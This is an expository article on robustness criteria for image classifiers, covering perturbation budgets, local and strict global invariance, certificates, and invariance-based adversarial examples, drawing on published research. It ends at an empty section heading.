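# Robustness criteria for classifiers beyond strict global invariance

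## Classifiers, neighbourhoods and what robustness means

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Researchers usually call a classifier robust if small changes to the input don't change the label. Much of the interest in this property goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made a network misclassify images by adding a "hardly perceptible perturbation".

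Most of the work since then has gone into attacking and defending classifiers, but a more basic question is what "robust" should require. Near some inputs, a small change turns one thing into another, and near others, nobody can be certain which label is right. A classifier that never changes its label in these cases is not obviously better. Researchers have proposed weaker criteria for them, all built from the same few parts: a function, a distance, a limit on that distance (the budget), and a way to decide the right answer.

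### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

A neural network computes a number for each possible label, called a score or logit, and predicts the label with the highest score. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, write this as F(x) = argmax f<sub>i</sub>(x), where f<sub>i</sub>(x) is the score of label i at input x. Many networks then apply softmax, a function that turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 and can be read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes the predicted label. If a picture has scores of 4.1 for "cat", 3.9 for "dog" and −2 for "truck", the prediction is "cat", by a margin of 0.2.

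The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes, where the two highest scores tie. An input's distance from that boundary depends on both its margin and how steeply the scores change as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant is the most a score can change per unit of change in the input. The function 3x, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.3. A margin of 0.2 may be ample if the constant is small, but it guarantees almost no robustness if the constant is in the thousands.

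Nothing so far depends on whether the classifier is correct. Judging correctness requires a true label, which is the label an input has according to some reference standard. For photographs the standard is usually the judgement of a group of human labellers, and for artificial data it is the rule that generated the data. A handwritten digit that every reader takes for a 7 has the true label 7, whatever scores a network assigns to it.

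### Distances and budgets

Calling a change "small" requires a way to measure distance. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the three distances in common use, treating an image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference.

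In a grey image of 100 pixels, brightening four pixels by 0.5 gives an ℓ0 distance of 4, an ℓ2 distance of 1 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5. Brightening all 100 by 0.03 gives respective distances of 100, 0.3 and 0.03. The faint overall change is therefore smaller by ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but much larger by ℓ0. Carlini and Wagner decline to name a best distance, and add that none matches human perception perfectly.

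The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that a robustness criterion considers. For images, it is usually 8/255 in ℓ∞. Image files ordinarily store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every red, green and blue value change at once by up to eight levels in either direction, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes. It also ranks CIFAR-10 models under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 permits larger changes when measured in ℓ2. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

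*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why a change of 3% per pixel can matter. If each value changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score rises by almost 1, although each value contributes very little. For a fixed ε, the total effect grows with the number of pixels.

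The choice of 8/255 is open to dispute. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. This would justify a much smaller budget, which would still be useful, since Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet network by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10 because even simple detection algorithms spot nearly all the altered images. Croce and colleagues instead base their choice on the true label staying the same throughout the permitted range. That is an assumption about the pictures and the people who label them, and limiting the distance does not guarantee it.

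### Adversarial examples, local robustness and robust accuracy

The neighbourhood of an input x is the set of all inputs within ε of it. A classifier F is locally robust at x if it gives one label to the whole neighbourhood:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

This definition does not depend on the true label, so a network that labels a photograph of a dog "truck" is locally robust at that photograph if it also labels every nearby picture "truck".

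Definitions of an adversarial example usually involve the true label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines an adversarial example for an input x with true label y as an input x′ within ε of x for which F(x′) ≠ y. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) instead compares F(x′) with the classifier's own prediction F(x). The two definitions agree wherever the classifier is right about x, which is the case people mostly have in mind. Both compare F(x′) with a label for x rather than with the true label of x′.

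Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is generally infeasible; Croce and colleagues note that for ℓp neighbourhoods the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. RobustBench therefore estimates it with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. The estimate is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because another attack might succeed where these four failed.

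*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leaderboard's figures. Across 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, accuracy averages 87.49% on unaltered images and robust accuracy averages 53.44%. The most robust model has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it classifies roughly 18 in 100 test images correctly when they are unaltered but not when they are perturbed. The best networks trained without regard to robustness classify 99.5% of unaltered images correctly.

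Robust accuracy means little unless the perturbation budget is stated. For one network design and one training method on CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracies of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is only slightly above the 10% that a function labelling every picture "cat" would score at any budget, because a tenth of the test pictures are cats and no perturbation can change the function's output.

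### Training on attacks, and proving that none can succeed

The standard way to make a network more robust is adversarial training: train it on the worst perturbation one can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

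where θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the label y. The inner maximum is an attack. Starting from a random point in the neighbourhood, the program moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeats. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked image.

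In adversarial training, the network learns from the perturbed image with the label of the original. Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained on a simpler one-step attack, compared this to requesting labels for new points from a labeller who copies the label of the nearest known point. Copying does no harm if the true label is constant across the neighbourhood, but if it changes, the procedure trains the network on wrong answers.

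Surviving an attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack may have been poor. Defensive distillation, which trains one network on another's softened outputs, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's three new attacks against it succeeded on 100% of the images they tried.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the label, so it holds even against attacks not yet invented. The simplest kind uses the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the top score is 5, its nearest rival is 2, and neither score can change by more than 4 per unit of distance. Within a budget of 0.3, the top score cannot fall below 3.8 and the rival cannot rise above 3.2, so the label cannot change. Leino and colleagues build this calculation into the network. At a budget of 0.4, the bounds become 3.4 and 3.6, and the proof fails. The label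 may still be stable there, because the two scores need not both change at their maximum rate in the worst direction. The share of inputs certified as both correct and stable is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound.

### A classifier on the unit interval

In a simple example of this problem, the inputs are numbers spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The true label is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward, and the budget is 0.1. Because each input is a single number, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances both equal the absolute difference between two inputs.

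The natural classifier copies the rule, returning 1 when x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so it labels every input correctly. It is also Bayes-optimal, meaning it gives each input its most probable label and so makes the fewest errors possible. A Bayes-optimal classifier can still make errors when the input doesn't determine the label. If 70% of the people who draw a certain squiggle mean a 1 and 30% mean a 7, the Bayes-optimal classifier labels it 1 and is wrong 30% of the time, which is the lowest error rate possible for a classifier given only the squiggle.

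The classifier is locally robust at x = 0.2, because every point in the neighbourhood from 0.1 to 0.3 gets the label 0. It is not locally robust at x = 0.45, because the neighbourhood from 0.35 to 0.55 contains both labels. The same is true of every input between 0.4 and 0.6, since its neighbourhood extends across 0.5, where the label changes. These inputs make up 20% of the total, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 80%, even though it labels every input correctly.

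No other classifier would score higher. For each input a between 0.3 and 0.5, the neighbourhoods of a and a + 0.2 meet at a + 0.1. Robust correctness at a requires the label 0 at that point, while robust correctness at a + 0.2 requires the label 1, so any classifier fails on at least one of the two inputs. These pairs make up 40% of the inputs, so every classifier fails on at least 20%. A classifier that switches at 0.4 instead of 0.5 also reaches 80% robust accuracy, the same as the perfect classifier, even though it mislabels a tenth of all inputs.

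The cause is the assumption behind the budget, that the true label stays the same within that distance of each input. The assumption fails for a fifth of this interval, and with real data one often cannot tell whether it holds. Izza and Marques-Silva fitted a one-number classifier to five training points. The nearest points with opposite labels were at 0.4 and 0.7, and the fitted boundary fell at about 0.695, so the training point at 0.7 has an adversarial example well within a budget of 0.1. Five points are not enough to determine where between 0.4 and 0.7 the true label changes, or therefore whether this adversarial example is a defect.

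Local robustness concerns one input at a time. Izza and Marques-Silva also state a global version, strict global invariance, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label. Leino and colleagues remark that only a degenerate model could meet this requirement. The remaining questions are whether a classifier can be invariant everywhere and still assign more than one label, and whether it should be invariant around an input such as 0.45.

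## Why only a constant classifier is invariant everywhere

Strict global invariance demands local robustness at every input at once. For a classifier F and a budget ε > 0, the requirement is

$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x') \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

If the input space is connected, meaning roughly that it is all one piece, only constant classifiers, which give every input the same label, satisfy strict global invariance. This is true however small ε is, and whether F is a neural network, a decision tree or a person.

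### The proof

Suppose F gives two inputs, a and b, different labels. Draw the straight line from a to b and cut it into N equal steps, with N large enough that no step is longer than ε. The ends of the steps form a row of inputs,

$$z_k = a + \tfrac{k}{N}(b - a), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N.$$

The row starts at a and ends at b. If every neighbouring pair in it shared a label, then a and b would have the same label, but they don't. So some neighbouring pair has different labels. Those two inputs are at most ε apart, which violates the requirement.

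If a is a picture of a cat and b is a picture of a truck, the inputs between them are cross-fades from one to the other. Any two pictures are at most 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so 32 steps of at most 8/255 are enough to get from a to b. A classifier that labels a and b differently must change its label on at least one of those steps.

The proof requires the straight line between two inputs to stay inside the input space. This holds for pictures, because a blend of two pictures is another picture. In some connected spaces, bends or holes block the straight line, but a chain of steps, each no longer than ε, still joins any two inputs, and the rest of the argument is the same.

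On the unit interval with a budget of 0.1, a walk from 0.2 to 0.8 visits 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The perfect classifier labels these 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, so it violates invariance between 0.4 and 0.5. A classifier with its boundary elsewhere violates invariance there instead. Only "always 0" and "always 1" are invariant everywhere, and each is right about half of the inputs. Their robust accuracy, the usual measure of robustness, is also 50%, compared with 80% for the perfect classifier.

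The proof produces one bad pair but doesn't show how many others there are. The perfect classifier is not locally robust on about 20% of inputs at a budget of 0.1 and on about 0.2% at a budget of 0.001. That is a large practical difference, but strict global invariance is a yes-or-no property, and the classifier fails it at both budgets. *CAMUS* (2019), a framework for specifying what perception systems should do, sets aside a pairwise global property as intractable to verify. If the property compares labels across a connected space, no computation is needed, since every classifier that assigns more than one label fails.

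### Inputs that fail at every budget

In Proposition 2, Izza and Marques-Silva prove the same impossibility for real-valued inputs. They also prove, in Proposition 3, that every non-constant classifier has at least one input where it is not locally robust for any ε, however small.

One way to find such an input is to start with the line segment between two inputs with different labels and halve it repeatedly, each time keeping a half whose ends have different labels. In the running example, starting from 0 and 1 gives the intervals from 0 to 0.5, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.375 to 0.5, and so on, which close in on 0.5. Every neighbourhood of the limit contains two inputs with different labels, so at least one of them has a different label from the limit.

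Izza and Marques-Silva fitted a one-feature classifier to five training points. It returns 1 when 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 is at least 0, so its output changes at x ≈ 0.69459. It is locally robust for budgets up to about 0.29 at the training point 0.4, but only up to about 0.0054 at the training point 0.7. At the threshold, it is not locally robust for any positive budget.

Restricting inputs to discrete values makes little difference. If ε limits the number of features that can change (the ℓ0 distance), every classifier satisfies the rule when ε is below 1, because no change is allowed. At ε = 1, only a constant classifier satisfies it, because changing one feature at a time can turn any input into any other. The same is true for features rounded to a grid once ε reaches the grid's step size, and the usual ε for images is eight times that size.

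Izza and Marques-Silva also searched for violations in 13 image classifiers, eight trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and five on CIFAR-10. They used binarized networks, whose neurons output only two values, because logic solvers handle these better than ordinary networks. They encoded two copies of each network and used a solver to look for two inputs that differ by no more than the allowed amount but get different labels. The solver found a pair for all 13 networks, even when only one input value could change, and the searches took between 0.13 and 158 seconds. The theorem guarantees such a pair for any non-constant classifier, so these results don't show a flaw specific to these networks. The search also didn't require the two inputs to look like digits or photographs.

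### The case against certification

From these results Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that nobody can certify robustness at all (their Proposition 4). The argument goes as follows:

1. A classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input x, one can easily obtain a guarantee that its prediction is "constant within some set around x". They take this definition from a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.
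2. "Some set" means a ball of radius ε, with one ε for all inputs. The definition then amounts to strict global invariance.
3. Every point of the input space counts, whether or not it would ever turn up in practice. Verification tools based on automated reasoning make this assumption.
4. Every non-constant classifier has an input where local robustness fails for every ε.
5. So the robustness of a non-constant classifier cannot be certified.

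They then discuss VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers (programs that try to prove or refute properties of a network). The competition takes its test inputs from existing datasets. They argue that if the sample misses the failing inputs, the verdict "robust" is false, and if it includes one, the verdict "not robust" was certain from the start. They call the ongoing work on proving robustness misguided, but they would keep the tools for computing explanations of a classifier's predictions.

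Failing inputs provably exist, so any reply has to dispute the interpretation of "certified", the use of a single fixed ε, or the decision to count every point.

### What a certificate covers

In this field, a certificate usually concerns a single input. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, which appeared before Izza and Marques-Silva's paper, define a certifier as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each input. A sound certifier returns 1 only where the classifier is locally robust, but it may return 0 for any input. In the running example, a sound certifier can return 1 for 0.2 and 0 for 0.45, and the failure at 0.5 contradicts neither answer. Izza and Marques-Silva write that someone who tested the one-feature classifier only on the training data would wrongly declare it robust for budgets below 0.0054. That declaration would be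 wrong if it covered every input, but it is correct for the five training points.

The tests in VNN-COMP also have this form. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification instance as a network, one input, the input's correct class and the ball around the input. "Robust" can be the right verdict on an instance even if the network fails outside that ball, so the claim that all such verdicts are false is wrong.

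The competition may still mislead because nobody knows the right answers to its instances. Troxell and colleagues report that the competition decides by majority vote when verifiers disagree over numerical tolerances, and treats an instance as robust when no verifier finds a counterexample. They built instances whose answers they could prove in advance, and used them to find numerical problems and an implementation bug in popular verifiers.

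Izza and Marques-Silva are right, however, that local results guarantee nothing about unchecked inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues had already listed this as a drawback of local robustness in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

The radius ε also need not be fixed, because "some set around x" allows it to depend on x. *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (2026) uses the distance from an input to the set where the top scores tie, because any path to another label must meet that set. In the running example, this distance is |x − 0.5|, which is 0.3 at x = 0.2 and 0.001 at x = 0.499. Robustness also varied between inputs in a real network for aircraft collision avoidance, which *Reluplex* (2017) tested at five arbitrary inputs. The network was locally robust at three of them for a budget of 0.1, the largest tried,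 while the limit at the other two was between 0.025 and 0.05.

Letting the radius vary doesn't make the classifier robust at every input, since the radius is zero at 0.5. This matters little, because a random draw from the interval has probability zero of landing exactly on 0.5. The more serious limitation is that a certificate of radius 0.001 at 0.499 is of little use to anyone worried about changes of 0.1.

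One could still object to counting every point, since most of image space is static that no camera will ever record, and the failing inputs may well be there. Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this objection. They answer that researchers infer the distribution of inputs from a negligible fraction of the space, and that inputs unlikely under that distribution are still possible. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) add the practical difficulty that a proof restricted to meaningful images needs a formal description of them, and generally there isn't one.

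This seems to me a good answer for an absolute guarantee about all future inputs, but many uses of certificates need less. One can sample inputs as they occur, run the certifier on each, and report the share that the certifier approves and the classifier labels correctly. Mangal and colleagues note that standard statistical bounds relate this share to the share in the whole distribution. The resulting claim is about how often the classifier is robust, so a few failing inputs do not refute it.

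### Gaps between the classes

Suppose, then, that only the set S of inputs that can occur matters. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) compares a global requirement with one that covers only the sequence of inputs a classifier actually receives. A classifier that meets the global requirement passes on every sequence. But a classifier that passes on one sequence can still fail the global requirement, because its outputs may differ at two nearby inputs outside that sequence.

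Invariance on S is a weaker requirement than invariance everywhere, and a non-constant classifier can meet it if S has gaps. If any two members of S with different true labels are more than ε apart, a classifier that labels all of S correctly is invariant on S, because two members within ε of each other have the same true label. The proof by small steps fails here because a path between members with different labels would have to include a step outside S.

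If we change the running example so that inputs strictly between 0.42 and 0.58 never occur, the gap of 0.16 is wider than the budget of 0.1, so the perfect classifier never gives different labels to two occurring inputs within 0.1 of each other. But the classifier is not locally robust at 0.42, because the neighbourhood of 0.42 extends to 0.52 and includes inputs with the label 1. Those inputs never occur naturally, but an attacker can produce them. Moving the boundary doesn't help, since 0.5 is within 0.1 of both 0.42 and 0.58 and can have only one label.

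Robustness over full neighbourhoods therefore requires a gap twice as wide. Leino and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that if a classifier is locally robust at two inputs and labels them differently, the inputs are more than 2ε apart. If they were any closer, their midpoint would be within ε of both, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. With a gap from 0.39 to 0.61, which is 0.22 wide, the perfect classifier is locally robust at every input that occurs.

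For a finite set of inputs S, a gap of more than 2ε between members with different labels is also enough. A classifier can give every point of the space the label of its nearest member of S. A point within ε of some member is then more than ε from every member with a different label, so it gets the nearby member's label. Leino and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a classifier with a single Lipschitz constant for the whole space can certify all of S, although they caution that training may not find such a classifier.

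The gap needed between classes depends on where the changed inputs come from. If they are themselves ordinary inputs, such as two photographs of the same dog, a gap of more than ε is enough. If an attacker can add arbitrary noise, the classes need to be more than 2ε apart.

The separation also matters for interpreting a certified score. Mangal and colleagues prove that the score remains a lower bound on accuracy under attack when that accuracy is judged by the true label of the attacked input. They assume that differently labelled inputs are at least 2ε apart and that the true labelling is locally robust at every input that occurs. They consider the separation well supported by measurements on image datasets.

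The assumption fails in the original running example, which has no gap. The classifier that switches at 0.4 instead of 0.5 has a robust accuracy of 80%, so a perfect certifier would report 80%. But an attacker can move any input between 0.3 and 0.6 to a point between 0.4 and 0.5, where the classifier's label is wrong. This reduces accuracy under attack to 70%, below the supposed lower bound.

### Stable scores and changing labels

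An earlier definition of global robustness avoids the impossibility by comparing scores instead of labels. *Reluplex* requires that a small change in the input moves every score only a little:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f_i(x) - f_i(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{for every label } i.$$

Here ε is still the distance between inputs, and δ is how much a score may change; the original swaps the two letters. One reason Katz and colleagues give for this definition is that two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary need only get a "similar (instead of identical)" classification. The definition also uses one pair of numbers for a whole region instead of a separate distance for each input.

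Non-constant classifiers can satisfy this definition, but their labels can still change. In the running example, let the score for label 1 be x and the score for label 0 be 1 − x, with ties going to label 1. This reproduces the perfect classifier, and changing the input by 0.1 changes each score by 0.1, so the definition holds with δ = 0.1. But moving the input from 0.45 to 0.55 swaps the two scores and changes the label.

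Choosing a smaller δ does not solve the problem by itself, because δ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. Dividing both scores by 100 reduces δ to 0.001 without changing any label. Izza and Marques-Silva object that conditions on output values are uninteresting for classification, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen likewise hold that score stability does not capture what we want from a classifier.

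Checking global robustness also takes a lot of computation. The solver has to handle two copies of the network and a large region of inputs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could do this only for networks with a few dozen nodes, compared with several hundred for local robustness. As an interim compromise, they suggested checking the stability of the scores around one input at a time. On a collision-avoidance network, with the input distance fixed at 0.018, one of five inputs failed when the limit on score changes, δ, was 0.01 or 0.02 and passed when it was 0.03. The proof for 0.03 took about two and a half hours on five machines.

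The score-based definition remains in use. *gRoMA* (2023), a tool for measuring global robustness, restates it as the probability that a score moves by less than δ. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness, and lists both the score-based version and one that lets the classifier abstain. A claim that a network is "globally robust" may therefore apply to its scores without establishing whether its labels can change.

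Score stability keeps the label the same where the top score exceeds every other score by more than 2δ, for the same reason that a Lipschitz certificate works. With the scores x and 1 − x, the margin is |2x − 1|, which exceeds 0.2 when x is below 0.4 or above 0.6. Inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 have too small a margin, and they are the ones whose neighbourhoods reach the boundary.

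## When a small change alters the true class

No classifier that assigns more than one label can be invariant everywhere, and around some inputs invariance would be a mistake. Some neighbourhoods contain inputs with different true labels, so a classifier that gives every input in such a neighbourhood the same label misclassifies some of them.

In the running example, a classifier that is both correct and locally robust at 0.45 has to return 0 for every input from 0.35 to 0.55. It therefore misclassifies the inputs from 0.5 to 0.55, which are 5% of the total.

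*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls a perturbation semantic if it changes the true label and a nuisance if it doesn't. If the true class changes at 0.5, moving an input from 0.45 to 0.55 is semantic and moving it from 0.2 to 0.3 is a nuisance. A classifier should ignore nuisances, but local robustness requires it to ignore every perturbation within the budget, including any semantic ones.

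### Two kinds of adversarial example

Write O(x) for the true label of x, and start from an input x that the classifier F labels correctly. An ordinary adversarial example changes the prediction through a perturbation that leaves the true label alone:

$$F(x^*) \ne F(x), \qquad O(x^*) = O(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes and the prediction stays the same:

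$$F(x^*) = F(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

A classifier with examples of the second kind is excessively invariant. The usual tests for adversarial examples never check the condition on O(x\*).

The same input can be an ordinary adversarial example or an invariance-based one, depending on the starting point. Suppose the true label is 0 at 0.45 and 1 at both 0.55 and 0.65, but a classifier switches from 0 to 1 at 0.6, so it mislabels 0.55 as 0. Moving from 0.65 to 0.55 gives an ordinary adversarial example, because the prediction drops to 0 while the true label stays 1. A standard robustness test counts this as an error. Moving from 0.45 to 0.55 gives an invariance-based example, because the prediction stays 0 while the true label rises to 1. In this case, the test counts the classifier as robustly correct.

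Jacobsen and colleagues introduced invariance-based examples with no budget limiting the size of the change, and found them using a network that can run in reverse. The network converts an image into a list of numbers without losing any information, then classifies the image from only the first 1,000 numbers, which are the scores for the ImageNet classes. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from a second and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of the widely used ResNet-18. A similar attack on ResNet-152, which is not reversible, produced pictures with nearly matching scores, so the problem is not limited to reversible networks.

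In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) added a limit on how much an attacker can change the input. They point out that the attack is trivial without this limit, because an attacker given a picture of an 8 can look for any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. With the limit, the attack succeeds only if people see a different class inside the neighbourhood where the robustness criterion requires a constant label.

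Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argue in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust training can make this failure more common. Their extreme case is the constant classifier, which has no ordinary adversarial examples but keeps its label however much the input changes. Their more realistic case is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Most pixels in MNIST are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves one across the threshold, and the classifier is very robust in ℓ∞. But within the same limit, an attacker can fade a stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on a background of 0. A person sees both strokes at similar strength, while the rounded image is unchanged.

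The 2019 paper also gives an artificial example in which each kind of attack misses errors that the other finds. Points lie on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to label each point "inner" or "outer". It measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates, and still scores nearly 100% on test data. An attacker can shift some of an outer point's length into the ignored coordinates. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now labels it "inner", which makes it an ordinary adversarial example. An attacker can also lengthen an inner point along the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere. The measured distance doesn't change, so the classifier still labels the point "inner", which makes it an invariance-based example. Ordinary attacks fail on every inner point and invariance-based attacks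 fail on every outer point, so testing with only one kind can badly underestimate the errors.

### Turning one digit into another

To test real networks, Tramèr and colleagues needed small edits that change the label people give an image. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust at large perturbation budgets.

To alter an 8, for example, the program takes the training images with other labels and slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them, which shouldn't change what digit they show. It then finds the one closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. For the ℓ0 version of the attack, it groups the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5 into clusters and tries copying different combinations of clusters into the 8. A network trained to generate digits scores how plausible each result is as a 3. This step removes unnecessary edits and halves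 the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differ from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. For the ℓ∞ version, the program moves every pixel towards the target image as far as the perturbation limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original. The program succeeded on 55 of 100 images with the ℓ0 attack, on 21 with the ℓ∞ attack at a budget of 0.3, and on 37 at a budget of 0.4. The handmade ℓ∞ edits succeeded 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% of the time at 0.4. The people agreed almost perfectly on the unmodified digits, so the changed labels were not simply due to carelessness.

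The researchers then ran several networks on the edited images that people had labeled differently from the originals. The table compares each network's robust accuracy, judged by the original labels, with how often it gave the label people chose. ABS and Binary-ABS compare an image with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS also rounds the pixels to black or white.

| Network | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
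|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The two networks with high robust accuracy at 0.3 agreed with people on none of the relabelled images at that budget. This result comes from few images. If the program changed people's labels on 21 images at 0.3, each image is worth about 5 percentage points. The undefended network also got most of these images wrong, so robust training worsened an existing weakness. The difference between the undefended and defended networks was clearer for the ℓ0 images, where the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time and the defended ones between 27% and 58%.

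A certificate does not protect against this. One network in the study came with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of the MNIST test images correctly under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had edited at that budget, the network returned the original label 96% of the time and the label that people chose 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it matched people 12% of the time. A function that always repeated the original label would agree with people about as often, since they had changed their labels on 37% of the first set and 88% of the second. The proof is correct, but it establishes that the prediction stays constant, which is wrong for images whose true class has changed.

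### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network can be wrong about so many images close to the test images and still do well on the test images themselves. Collected data may omit the inputs that would expose the error, and cleaning the data can make an irrelevant feature look informative.

They prove this for an artificial task with two classes, z = 1 and z = −1, each equally likely. The first feature, x<sub>1</sub> = z/2, determines the true label, which is the sign of x<sub>1</sub>. Since x<sub>1</sub> is always 0.5 or −0.5, no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the true label. The second feature is larger but unreliable:

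$$x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/k), \\ -z & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The remaining d features are noisy numbers drawn around z/√d with variance k. In the wider world, k is large. At k = 100, for example, x<sub>2</sub> has the same sign as z only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless. But people who assemble datasets discard odd cases, and the construction models this by reducing k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.02, x<sub>2</sub> has the same sign as z about 99% of the time. The construction also adds a few wrong labels, with probability δ, so x<sub>1</sub> doesn't perfectly predict the labels.

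No perturbation smaller than 1 can change the output of a classifier that returns the sign of x<sub>2</sub>, because x<sub>2</sub> is always 1 or −1. Leaving aside the wrong labels, this classifier's robust accuracy on the cleaned data is at least 1 − α/2, or 99% in this case, even at a budget of 0.99. But an attacker with that budget can flip the sign of x<sub>1</sub>, and with it the true label, for every input without changing the classifier's output. Its agreement with the true label under attack is therefore 0%.

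The Bayes-optimal classifier for the cleaned data is instead too sensitive to small changes. It agrees with the true label at least 1 − δ of the time on unperturbed inputs, but it also gives weight of order 1/√d to each of the d noisy features. If an attacker moves each of them by an amount of order 1/√d, the effects add up to a fixed amount that can reverse the prediction, while x<sub>1</sub> barely moves. When d is large, this takes only a tiny budget. Training for accuracy therefore gives this oversensitive classifier, while training for robust accuracy at a large budget can give one that relies on the wrong feature.

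This example is constructed, so it doesn't prove that real networks behave the same way. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a counterpart in MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count should have little bearing on whether a digit is an 8, but in this dataset it is fairly predictive and remains so under ℓ∞ noise of 0.4.

If the cause is an irrelevant feature, one remedy is to vary that feature during training so that it stops being predictive. The researchers tried this by rotating and shifting the digits before adding the adversarial noise. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the relabelled images, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

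### Training against both failures

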